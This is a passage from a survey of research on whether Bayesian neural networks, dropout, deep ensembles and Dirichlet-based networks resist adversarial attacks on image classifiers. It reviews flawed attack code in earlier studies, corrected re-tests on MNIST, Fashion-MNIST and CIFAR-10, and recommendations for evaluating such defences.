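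Smith and Gal conclude that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their own table every attack succeeded more often with dropout on, at both perturbation limits. Dropout also lowered this model's clean accuracy, which may explain part of the difference. They "do not claim that dropout alone provides a very convincing defence", since attacks still succeeded with changes too small to see. They attribute this weakness to dropout underestimating uncertainty, and expect better posterior approximations to resist attacks more effectively.

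Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, compared several approximations to the posterior on the spheres problem, with 500 dimensions and 1,000 training points. Their model, logistic regression on the squared coordinates, is simple enough to sample accurately and can still represent a spherical boundary. The attacker could move anywhere on a sphere and tried to maximise the probability of the wrong class. Bekasov and Murray then drew a second set of 1,000 models and evaluated it at the point the attacker had found.

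| Method | Average probability of correct class | Highest probability of wrong class | Same point, second set of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single most probable weights | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap (models trained on resampled data) | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace (a bell curve around the best weights) | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational (a simple distribution fitted to the posterior) | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
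| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| The same, with a prior that exploits the symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

With accurate sampling, the model still misclassified the input, but with a confidence of only 0.558, so a gate could reject it. Bekasov and Murray stress that detecting adversarial examples is not the same as fixing them. The second set of models classified the point correctly, so the attacker had exploited the particular models in the first set. Bootstrap models offered almost no protection, and the Laplace approximation gave uncertain predictions for every input.

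In the last row, the attacker caused no errors. This supports Gal and Smith's invariance condition, but Bekasov and Murray chose the prior because they already knew the right boundary was a sphere. Carbone and colleagues later cited these results as evidence about Bayesian neural networks trained with HMC, although the results came from logistic regression and a different sampler.

### Why the average gradient might vanish

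Carbone's argument does not use a rejection gate. To attack a Bayesian network with FGSM or PGD, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss averaged over the posterior. Let M be the data surface, meaning the set of all inputs that the data distribution can produce, and let p(w|D) be the posterior over weights w given the data D. The theorem states that, for almost every x on M,

average over w ~ p(w|D) of ∇ₓ L(f_w(x), y) = 0

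It assumes unlimited data, extremely wide and fully trained networks, a smooth surface M, and a prior that favours no particular weights.

Imagine images with only two pixels, which in every real image are equally bright. The real images then lie on the line x₁ = x₂ in a plane. Let s be the position along the line and t the distance from it, positive on one side and negative on the other. Training fixes a network's score along the line but not away from it, so two networks might compute

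A: g(s) + 5t  B: g(s) − 5t

where a positive score means the correct class. Both give every real image the same score. If g(s) = 1, an attacker can fool A by moving just past t = −0.2, and B by moving just past t = 0.2. The average of the two is g(s), which does not change with t, so neither move fools it.

The general proof follows the same idea:

1. With unlimited data and enough width, every network reaches zero loss everywhere on M. The loss is then constant along the surface, so any gradient must point off it.
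2. For every such network there is another with the same predictions on M and the opposite gradient at x. It can be constructed by adding a function that is zero on M and reverses the slope at x, and a wide enough network can represent the sum.
3. The two networks fit the data equally well. Under the assumed prior they receive equal weight, and their gradients cancel.

Step 1 also implies that even a single network would have no gradient at x if the data filled every dimension around it. On this account, gradient attacks work only because real images occupy a thin part of the space of possible images.

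The weak point is step 3. That each network has a mirror image doesn't prove that networks with one slope have the same total probability as networks with the opposite slope. The same six researchers later described the cancellation as a conjecture and proved a version of it in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022). They use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that has simple formulas. The network's average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training images.

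Suppose the similarity between two images depends on their dot product. In the two-pixel example, every training image has the form (b, b). Moving the input off the line, in the direction (1, −1), changes its dot product with each training image by a multiple of b − b, which is zero. The similarities therefore stay the same, so the average prediction has no slope in that direction. The proof covers most commonly used similarity functions and any number of training images.

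However, the proof requires M to be a flat surface through the origin, and nothing suggests that real images lie on one. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, provided that only nearby training images influence a prediction, but they do not prove this. They improve on the first version by proving the result for the network's output rather than its loss, because a smooth loss that cannot fall below zero has zero gradient wherever it reaches zero, even for a single vulnerable network.

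### A zero gradient is not the same as robustness

The score can change sharply a short distance from a point where its slope is zero. If we subtract 100t² from both networks' scores in the two-pixel example, their scores on the line stay the same, and their slopes away from the line still cancel on it. But the average score is now g(s) − 100t², which for g(s) = 1 falls to zero at t = 0.1. An adversarial example therefore lies just beyond that distance, although the average gradient at the original image is zero.

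An attacker could find it easily, because the slope is already −2 at t = 0.01 and PGD with a random start nearly always begins off the line. Carbone and colleagues claim their theorem shows that every gradient-based attack fails in the limit, but the theorem covers only gradients at points on M.

Real networks also do not reach the limit. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that only the mean of the off-surface gradient vanishes. The gradient still varies between networks, so each one can remain vulnerable. If the gradients of single networks have a typical size of 1 and random signs, the average over 100 networks still has a typical size of about 0.1. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so, as Carbone and colleagues warn, a tiny gradient can still guide an effective attack if its sign is meaningful. A white-box attacker can compute that sign exactly if the defender always uses the same 100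 networks.

With limited data, a network can also make mistakes on the surface itself, as it does on the spheres, and the cancellation does not affect gradients along the surface. Practical posteriors add another error. Variational inference, which takes less computation than HMC, often underestimates how widely plausible networks differ. Carbone and colleagues concede that there is no rigorous test of how close a given network is to the limit.

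### Experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks with HMC and with variational inference on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in the same format. The average gradient shrank as they sampled more networks, faster with HMC, and was close to zero by 100 samples. They then attacked 500 images with ε = 0.1, averaging gradients over 250 sampled networks. For comparison, they also ran a random attack that moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

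| Dataset and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

The random attack lowered accuracy the most in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that vanishing gradients make FGSM and PGD ineffective. It does show that, but it also shows that the gradient attacks missed adversarial examples within the budget that the random attack found. This is gradient masking, and the robust accuracy of the last network can be no higher than 74.4%. PGD was also weaker than FGSM in three rows, although PGD takes 15 steps and FGSM takes one.

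In a larger comparison of more than 1,000 Bayesian networks, those trained with HMC became more robust as they became more accurate, the reverse of the pattern in ordinary networks. Networks trained with variational inference showed no such benefit. Carbone and colleagues measured robustness here only by how far FGSM changed the predicted probabilities. They also used a different ε for each training method, so the trends within a method are informative but the levels can't be compared across methods.

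Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the attacks on networks with 512 hidden units and added the Carlini–Wagner attack. They used 50 sampled networks, with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Withstood FGSM | Withstood PGD | Withstood Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
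| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

PGD now beats FGSM in every row, as it should. HMC has a large advantage on MNIST, but it lowers clean accuracy by seven points there and by six on Fashion-MNIST. The budget of 0.1 is also less than half the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST in 2014. The variational network on MNIST withstood PGD on only 50.8% of images, compared with the 93.8% reported in 2020 for the same budget. The two networks had different training settings, and the 43-point gap suggests that the protection depends heavily on them.

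Bortolussi and colleagues also ran ZOO, which only queries the model's outputs, to test whether the protection extends beyond gradient attacks. The Bayesian networks again did better than ordinary ones, and those trained with HMC did best. But ZOO estimates the gradient by comparing outputs at slightly different inputs. If the average prediction is flat around an image, this estimate is also close to zero, even when an adversarial example lies further out. An attack that searches without estimating gradients, such as AutoAttack's Square Attack, would have been a more independent test.

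Other researchers had already taken up the argument. *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021), for example, cited the averaging of gradients as a reason Bayesian networks are more robust. Feng and colleagues later re-tested the claims with corrected attacks and reached the opposite conclusion.

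## 2018–2025: Bayesian networks re-tested with corrected attacks

Evidence against Bayesian robustness began to appear in 2018, first for Gaussian processes, the infinitely wide counterparts of Bayesian networks. Gaussian processes allow exact inference on small regression problems but still require approximation for classification. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. Feng and colleagues credit them with being the first to show that Bayesian detection of adversarial examples is vulnerable, although Carlini and Wagner had evaded the dropout detector a year earlier.

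Arno Blaas's doctoral thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2021), reported the first negative result for Bayesian neural networks. He found no difference in robustness between a network sampled by HMC and an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although Carbone and colleagues had reported high robustness for the same sampling method on the same datasets. In separate work, Blaas and Stephen Roberts (2021) found that a prior favouring small weights made variational networks more robust, because their output then changes less as the input changes, but that networks with this prior could not fit the data.

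Feng and colleagues examined the code of every study they knew of that claimed robustness for Bayesian neural networks, had public code and had not already been refuted. The four studies were by Smith and Gal, Carbone and colleagues, Bortolussi and colleagues, and Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), who had added a penalty to training to make Bayesian networks more robust. All four had errors that weakened the attack or made the defence look stronger than it was. Two other positive studies from 2021 had no public code.

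### Which average to attack

A Bayesian network predicts by averaging the probabilities of its sampled networks, so an attacker should raise the loss of that average. The code used by Carbone and Bortolussi instead computed a loss for each sampled network and averaged the gradients, which raises the average loss. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two sampled networks give the true class. The two objectives and their gradients with respect to the image are

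loss of the average: −ln[(p₁ + p₂)/2], with gradient −(∇p₁ + ∇p₂)/(p₁ + p₂)

average loss: −½(ln p₁ + ln p₂), with gradient −½(∇p₁/p₁ + ∇p₂/p₂)

Suppose two networks give the true class probabilities p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01. The gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction weights ∇p₁ and ∇p₂ equally. The gradient of the average loss weights them by 1/0.99 and 1/0.01, so 99% of the weight goes to the network that the attack has already fooled. The attack can then raise the average loss while hardly changing the averaged prediction. Lowering p₂ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the average loss, from 2.31 to 4.61, but lowers the averaged probability of the true class only from 0.5 to 0.495.

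Feng and colleagues use "expectation over transformation" to mean attacking the loss of the average output. They note that some researchers average the gradients instead, which is a weaker attack when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. Carlini and Wagner took a similar approach when they evaded the dropout detector by summing the losses of separate networks. Unlike cross-entropy, their loss stops changing once a network favours the target class by a set margin, so only the networks that haven't reached that margin affect the next step.

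### The second softmax and the missing gradients

Softmax is the function that turns raw class scores z into probabilities:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies softmax when it computes the loss. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so it has to apply softmax earlier. All four studies connected the two without changing the loss, so the software wrongly treated the probabilities as raw scores and applied softmax again.

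With ten classes, a network that is certain of its answer outputs the probabilities (1, 0, …, 0). The second softmax turns the 1 into e/(e + 9) = 0.23 and each 0 into 1/(e + 9) = 0.085. All probabilities after the second softmax lie between these two values, so the attacker's loss lies between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the correct loss has no upper limit. When the true class has probability 0.01, the gradient with respect to that probability has magnitude 100 for the correct loss and about 0.9 for the faulty one.

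A smaller gradient does not by itself stop FGSM or PGD, which use only its sign. With two classes, as in Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs problem, both versions of the loss rise whenever the averaged probability of the true class falls, so their gradients have the same sign. With ten classes, the faulty loss also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes, which can change the direction of the attack. The attack can also fail if a small gradient rounds to zero.

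Rounding was the third problem in Carbone and Bortolussi's code. Their networks produced very large raw scores, which can stop an attack, as Croce and Hein had described. If the true class scores 200 and every other class scores 0, each wrong class should get a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, and FGSM returns the original image. Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large fraction of the images.

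This is accidental gradient masking. Carbone's theory predicted that the average gradient would vanish, so zeros caused by rounding could easily be mistaken for confirmation. Feng and colleagues avoided the rounding by dividing the raw scores by 100 while they computed the attack. In a two-class case, scores of 200 and 0 become 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and a usable gradient. They then tested the resulting images on the original networks, so every successful attack defeated the actual defence.

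### How a faulty test favoured the detector

Smith and Gal's detection experiment had two further errors. The first was in batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network. It uses the mean and variance of the current batch during training, and should use fixed values afterwards. Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode and processed the clean, noisy and attacked images separately. The detector was supposed to identify an image's group from its uncertainty, but that uncertainty could depend on which group the image was processed with.

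The second error was that the code clipped the noisy images to the range from 0 to 1, although pixel values ran from 0 to 255. Nearly every value became 0 or 1, so the noisy images looked much alike and the network's model uncertainty for them was very low. The test counted noisy images as normal, so a detector that accepted them but rejected both clean and attacked images still earned a good score.

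After these corrections, Feng and colleagues attacked the cats-and-dogs network with ten-step PGD and a budget of 10/255. As the detector rejected more images, accuracy on the remaining images stayed flat or fell, which is no better than random rejection. Model uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues did not calculate an AUC, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 72.8% AUC that Smith and Gal reported for model uncertainty under BIM.

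When PGD was extended to 40 steps, the gradients began to shrink. A revised attack therefore targeted the same network with dropout switched off, then switched dropout back on and used another 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. Accuracy dropped to 2%, and the detector also failed.

### The corrected figures for accuracy

The table compares the accuracy that Carbone and colleagues published for MNIST with the results of the corrected attacks.

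| Network | Published, PGD | Corrected, no attack | Corrected, FGSM | Corrected, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 97.0% | 95.89% | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 93.8% | 97.35% | 51.45% | 0.07% |

These drops probably overstate the effect of the errors, because Feng and colleagues describe breaking these MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3, three times Carbone's. At a budget of 0.1, Bortolussi's variational network had still withstood PGD on 50.8% of MNIST images.

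The comparison is fairer on Fashion-MNIST, where both groups used a budget of 0.1. Carbone's HMC network withstood PGD on 82.6% of images, while the one Feng and colleagues trained, which had a different architecture, withstood it on 6.73%. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in code by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021). With both errors, an HMC network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 40% on Fashion-MNIST at the same budget, but they put the true figure at around 6%.

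Feng and colleagues re-tested Zhang's method with the same budgets but a corrected attack. Zhang's code took each gradient from one randomly chosen network and set the PGD step size to at least 10,000, although no pixel could move by more than 0.3. A step that large moves every pixel to the edge of its permitted range each time, so PGD never tests the values in between. The corrected attack used a step of one tenth of the budget and targeted the averaged prediction. Robust accuracy under PGD was already low with the original attack, and it fell further with the corrected one, from 11.38% to 4.22% at a budget of 0.16, where Zhang had claimed the largest benefit, and from 3.64% to 0.04% at 0.3.

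### Newer Bayesian networks under PGD

Flawed tests do not prove that Bayesian networks are vulnerable, so Feng and colleagues also trained their own. They used HMC, dropout, and two kinds of variational inference. The older kind fits a simple distribution to the weights. The newer kind, function-space variational inference, fits the distribution by its effect on the network's outputs. At the time, it gave some of the best uncertainty estimates for images. They ran PGD for 40 steps, averaging over 10 sampled networks at each step, and measured accuracy with 100 sampled networks. The first two datasets used a small four-layer network, and CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. Each cell shows accuracy before and after PGD.

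| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% → 0.57% | 92.33% → 6.73% | – |
| Dropout | 99.39% → 0.52% | 93.04% → 5.37% | 94.12% → 4.23% |
| Variational, weights | 99.21% → 0.64% | 92.58% → 5.50% | 94.75% → 5.25% |
| Variational, function space | 99.27% → 0.60% | 92.58% → 5.45% | 93.48% → 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% → 1.10% | 92.27% → 8.02% | 93.46% → 4.74% |

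No Bayesian method does meaningfully better than the ordinary network, and all of them do slightly worse on the first two datasets. By comparison, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit.

Real differences between networks might not show when every network's robust accuracy is near zero, so Feng and colleagues repeated the test with smaller budgets while varying the width of the prior, the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of training. Robust accuracy varied considerably with these settings and with the random seed, but the Bayesian networks still had no marked advantage. This variation is a reason to distrust comparisons between single networks at small budgets, which provided much of the earlier positive evidence.

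On CIFAR-10, the function-space network kept 43.85% accuracy under FGSM and the ordinary network 23.95%, but under PGD the gap shrank from twenty points to less than half a point. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which introduced a way to train Bayesian networks with less computation, used only FGSM to support its claim of better robustness on CIFAR-10, so its result doesn't show whether the network is robust or just hard to attack in a single step.

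### Attacking accuracy first and uncertainty second

To defeat a system that rejects uncertain inputs, Feng and colleagues devised a two-stage attack called PGD+:

1. Run 40 steps of PGD to make the averaged prediction wrong, using the network's own original prediction as the label.
2. From the image reached, run another 40 steps that lower total uncertainty, always staying within the budget around the original image.

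The attacker never needs the correct label. The second stage also tends to preserve the error, since the easiest way to lower the entropy of a wrong prediction is usually to make it more confident. In trials, PGD+ was stronger than 80 steps of PGD aimed at accuracy alone or at a weighted sum of both goals. Carlini and Wagner had similar trouble balancing the classifier's scores against dropout uncertainty in one objective.

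The measure of success was average selective accuracy. The test set is half clean and half attacked, and the detector rejects the most uncertain images first. The score is the mean accuracy on the remaining images, taken over each rejection rate from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly, accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector then removes the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images are gone. The worst detector removes the clean images first, so accuracy reaches 0% at the same point. Random rejection keeps accuracy at 50% throughout.

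Feng and colleagues treat accuracy as a straight line between these points, which puts the average between 12.5% and 87.5%, but the line should be curved. If a perfect detector removes 25 attacked images from a set of 100, then 50 of the remaining 75 are classified correctly, or 67%, while a straight line gives 75%. At rejection rate r the accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r), and averaging it gives bounds of about 15.3% and 84.7%. The difference is small, but some of the results below are closer to the minimum than they appear.

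| Network | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 99.95% | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
| MNIST, dropout | 99.97% | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
| MNIST, variational, weights | 99.98% | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
| MNIST, variational, function space | 98.84% | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 98.76% | 76.22% | 47.73% | 41.30% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 99.35% | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
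| CIFAR-10, variational, weights | 99.36% | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| CIFAR-10, variational, function space | 99.04% | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

The noise and FGSM columns can exceed the upper bound because the networks still classify most noisy images and some FGSM images correctly. More surprisingly, most PGD images passed the gate more easily than clean ones did, even though the attack was designed only to reduce accuracy. Feinman and colleagues had seen the same effect when they kept running BIM after the first misclassification. FGSM takes one step and usually stops where the network is still unsure, so tests that rely on it favour the detector.

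HMC kept 60.16% on MNIST, an exception to Feng and colleagues' description of "all methods failing under attack" and of results near the minimum. That is above the 50% of random rejection and more than twice the result for any other method on MNIST. HMC was also less confident in its errors. Its average negative log-likelihood, which grows as a network becomes more certain of a wrong answer, was 4.45 under PGD+, compared with at least 10.03 for the other methods.

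This result agrees with Smith and Gal's prediction that better approximations of the posterior would give more reliable uncertainty. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods were less robust than HMC on this measure. But they used only gradient attacks with 10 sampled networks per step, so 60.16% is only an upper bound. PGD+ was also not always the stronger of their two attacks, for example against dropout on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC fell to 41.30%, which was better than the other methods' 24% to 29% but worse than random rejection. Feng and colleagues also describe function-space inference as more robust than dropout and the older variational method on ResNet-18, but its lead on CIFAR-10 under PGD+ is less than half a percentage point.

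### What the re-test leaves open

Feng and colleagues say that the reasoning behind Carbone's theorem is correct and that they dispute only the experiments. Their results suggest that networks of practical size are too far from the theorem's limit to benefit from it.

The behaviour of accurate posteriors in large networks is also unknown. The study ran HMC only on the four-layer network, which has about 100,000 parameters, because the method requires so much computation, and on MNIST it used only 10,000 training images. It discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. Each sample took 20 steps of size 0.001, so the kept samples may cover only a small part of the posterior. The paper describes this set-up as reaching around 96% accuracy on MNIST but reports 99.26% in its results, which makes it harder to tell how well the sampler worked. A longer run might produce networks that disagree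 more under attack, but there is no evidence yet that such disagreement would also make the averaged prediction robust.

Feng and colleagues tested detection only at the standard budgets and suggested studying how it changes with weaker attacks. They also assumed a white-box attacker who can sample from the posterior and left transfer attacks from other models to future work.

### How to test a Bayesian network

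The errors led Feng and colleagues to a set of recommendations for anyone who attacks a Bayesian classifier:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, at least when the loss is convex.
2. Remove the second softmax from the loss.
3. Keep normalisation layers fixed, but leave dropout and other random parts switched on.
4. Watch the gradients during the attack. They should never vanish when the target is accuracy.
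5. Increase the budget until the model breaks. If it doesn't, look for gradient masking, and attack single networks drawn from the posterior.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger standard attack such as AutoAttack.
7. Attack everything the system uses to decide, including its uncertainty.

The fifth check is easy to run, and its result is hard to dispute. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so a reported accuracy above that level means the attack has failed.

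Some researchers have since adopted the attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains variational networks against several kinds of attack and tests them with PGD+ and an attack that raises entropy, among others. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) takes a more general approach, in which the attacker chooses a predictive distribution and changes the image until the network's output resembles it. By choosing a distribution with high entropy, the attacker can make the network unsure about ordinary digits, which a gate would then reject. The experiment supports the finding that an attacker can control Bayesian uncertainty, but it provides little evidence about larger models because its variational network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

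### Applied studies with attacks that ignore the uncertainty

Applied researchers still use dropout uncertainty as a safeguard and test it against attackers who don't try to evade it. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish photographs from images made by Stable Diffusion. Their system rejects a prediction when a weighted sum of six uncertainty scores is too high. Two come from dropout, one from a Gaussian process that uses the network's features, and three from the sensitivity of the loss to the network's weights.

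They ran FGSM and ten-step PGD against the classifier only. They applied the changes to standardised pixel values, so their largest budget, 0.05, is equivalent to only about 3/255. Under PGD at that budget, accuracy fell from 99.79% to 40.57%, and the classifier labelled all 8,000 generated images as photographs. The system used the entropy of the dropout prediction to reject 37.76% of the errors, averaged over both attacks and three budgets. It rejected about 28% under PGD alone, so the stronger attack was also harder to detect.

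The same dropout score accepted only 20.76% of correct predictions on unattacked images but 100% under attack. If the threshold was the same in both tests, the attacks must have lowered the uncertainty, as they did in Smith and Gal's experiments. The combined score rejected 61.41% of the errors. The Gaussian process rejected 80.45%, and nearly 100% under PGD. Yumlembam and colleagues consider the Gaussian process the most effective for rejecting errors. But Grosse and colleagues had attacked the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier seven years earlier, and an attacker who knew about this gate could try the same.

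Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, proposed dropout uncertainty as a warning signal for mine clearance. They trained a ResNet-50 on simulated images of landmines, grenades, projectiles and rockets, and ran it 100 times per image with dropout before the last layer. Their evidence on attacks comes from a single image. Its uncertainty rose from 0.222 to 5.614 under PGD with a budget of 0.03, but reached at most 0.555 under FGSM. A noisy training image that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, so a threshold low enough to catch the FGSM images would also reject that one.

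The large PGD value is also hard to interpret. Lekhak and colleagues define uncertainty as the variance of the outputs across runs. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the value of 5.614 presumably comes from raw class scores. An attack that increases all the scores also increases their variance, even if all 100 runs predict the same wrong class. Lekhak and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and warn that it may not work against every type of attack. PGD+ would be the natural next test because it searches for a wrong answer that is consistent across runs.

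## 2017–2025: Ensembles and networks that output their own uncertainty

Dropout runs and variational samples come from one round of training, which may be why an attacker can easily make them agree. Networks trained independently might be harder to fool together. In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which involve training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and averaging the networks' probabilities. Disagreement between the networks serves as model uncertainty, as disagreement between samples does in a Bayesian network. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten training runs and ten predictions per image, so other researchers designed single networks that output their own uncertainty in one pass.

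### Why separately trained networks fail together

Averaging the predictions of several networks improves accuracy on clean images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three small networks that each misclassified 8.3% to 8.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, and averaging their predictions reduced the error to 6.8%. But under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 6.6%. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of ten larger networks to about 0% with an attack at the usual budget of 8/255.

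Pang and colleagues found that their three networks had learned similar features. A perturbation that fools one of them is therefore likely to fool the others too.

Averaging even networks with little in common would give limited protection, because a white-box attacker can attack the average directly. Suppose K networks have loss gradients of equal length, all perpendicular to one another, so that a small step along one gradient leaves the other losses unchanged. A step along the average gradient raises every network's loss by 1/√K as much as a step of the same length aimed at that network alone. If the losses are roughly linear, fooling three such networks takes a perturbation about 1.7 times as long as fooling one. By this estimate, it would take about 76 networks to raise the Euclidean length needed on CIFAR-10 from Carlini and Wagner's 0.2 to 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes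 every pixel value by 8/255.

### Training an ensemble to disagree

Pang and colleagues tried to reduce transfer by training the networks together and rewarding disagreement. If the networks disagreed about the correct class, accuracy would suffer, so the reward applies only to how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes. For each training image, the method minimises

Σₖ Lₖ − α H(average prediction) − β ln D

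Lₖ is the cross-entropy of network k, and H is entropy. D measures diversity as the squared volume spanned by the networks' lists of wrong-class probabilities, each scaled to length 1. For two networks whose lists form an angle θ, D = 1 − cos²θ. This is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if no wrong class has a nonzero probability in both.

The entropy term is necessary because, without it, the networks would assign all the probability to the correct class and leave none to divide among the wrong ones. With Pang's setting of α = 2, three networks and ten classes, the optimum gives the correct class a probability of about 0.59 in every network. Each network then gives about 0.14 to each of three wrong classes, to which the other two networks give zero. Pang and colleagues hoped that a perturbation pushing one network from "dog" towards "car" would not affect the others similarly. But training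 enforces this pattern only on the training images, and an attacker can move away from them.

Against PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 0.01, accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary ensemble. With perturbations of up to 0.02, it was 30.4%, compared with 6.6%. Training took about 10% longer.

Tramèr and colleagues found these numbers suspicious. The diverse ensemble appeared to do better than adversarial training in some tests, such as BIM with a budget of 0.02 (31.0% against 27.8%). BIM also tended to be a stronger attack than PGD, although the two differ only in PGD's random start. Pang's attacks took ten steps of one tenth of the budget, so no pixel could move further than the budget. This may explain why PGD did worse, since a pixel that starts at one edge of the permitted range needs twenty such steps to reach the other.

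Tramèr and colleagues tested Pang's released model against progressively stronger attacks, keeping the perturbation budget at 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Pang's PGD | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| Adding the Brendel–Bethge attack | 5% |
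| Repeating it on the remaining images | 0% |

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. None of these changes exploited the diversity training. The ensemble had seemed robust because the original attacks stopped too soon.

Pang and colleagues had also used the diversity score D to detect larger attacks, with some success, but those attacks were not designed to control D. Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the ensemble's accuracy.

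They also broke two ensembles that introduced diversity in other ways. One trained each network on a different two-way split of the classes and combined the outputs like an error-correcting code. They reduced its accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%. Its reported accuracy was also nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where no ten-class classifier can do better than about 10%. The reported figures were too high because a chain of logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable. The other ensemble took a majority vote among networks with different numerical precision. PGD on the networks' average prediction reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%.

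In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) reported that redesigned code-based ensembles resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary ones, and that adversarial training improves them further. They acknowledge that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable.

### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

A Dirichlet-based network directly models the kind of spread seen in an ensemble's predictions. For each image, it outputs one positive number αᶜ per class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible lists of class probabilities. The average probability of class c is αᶜ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the numbers. A larger α₀ concentrates the distribution around that average.

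Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, treat the network's outputs as evidence. As *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes the method, the network computes a non-negative amount of evidence eᶜ for each class and sets αᶜ = eᶜ + 1. With K classes, the total evidence is α₀ − K. The share of belief that remains uncommitted is K/α₀, a formula that *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) also uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) distinguishes four cases, depending on whether one class dominates and whether the prediction is certain. With three classes, they might look like this:

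| Parameters | Average prediction | Total evidence | Uncommitted belief | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 1) | (0.83, 0.08, 0.08) | 9 | 0.25 | −2.98 |
| (2, 1, 1) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.96 |
| (10, 10, 10) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 27 | 0.10 | −2.27 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 | 1.00 | −0.69 |

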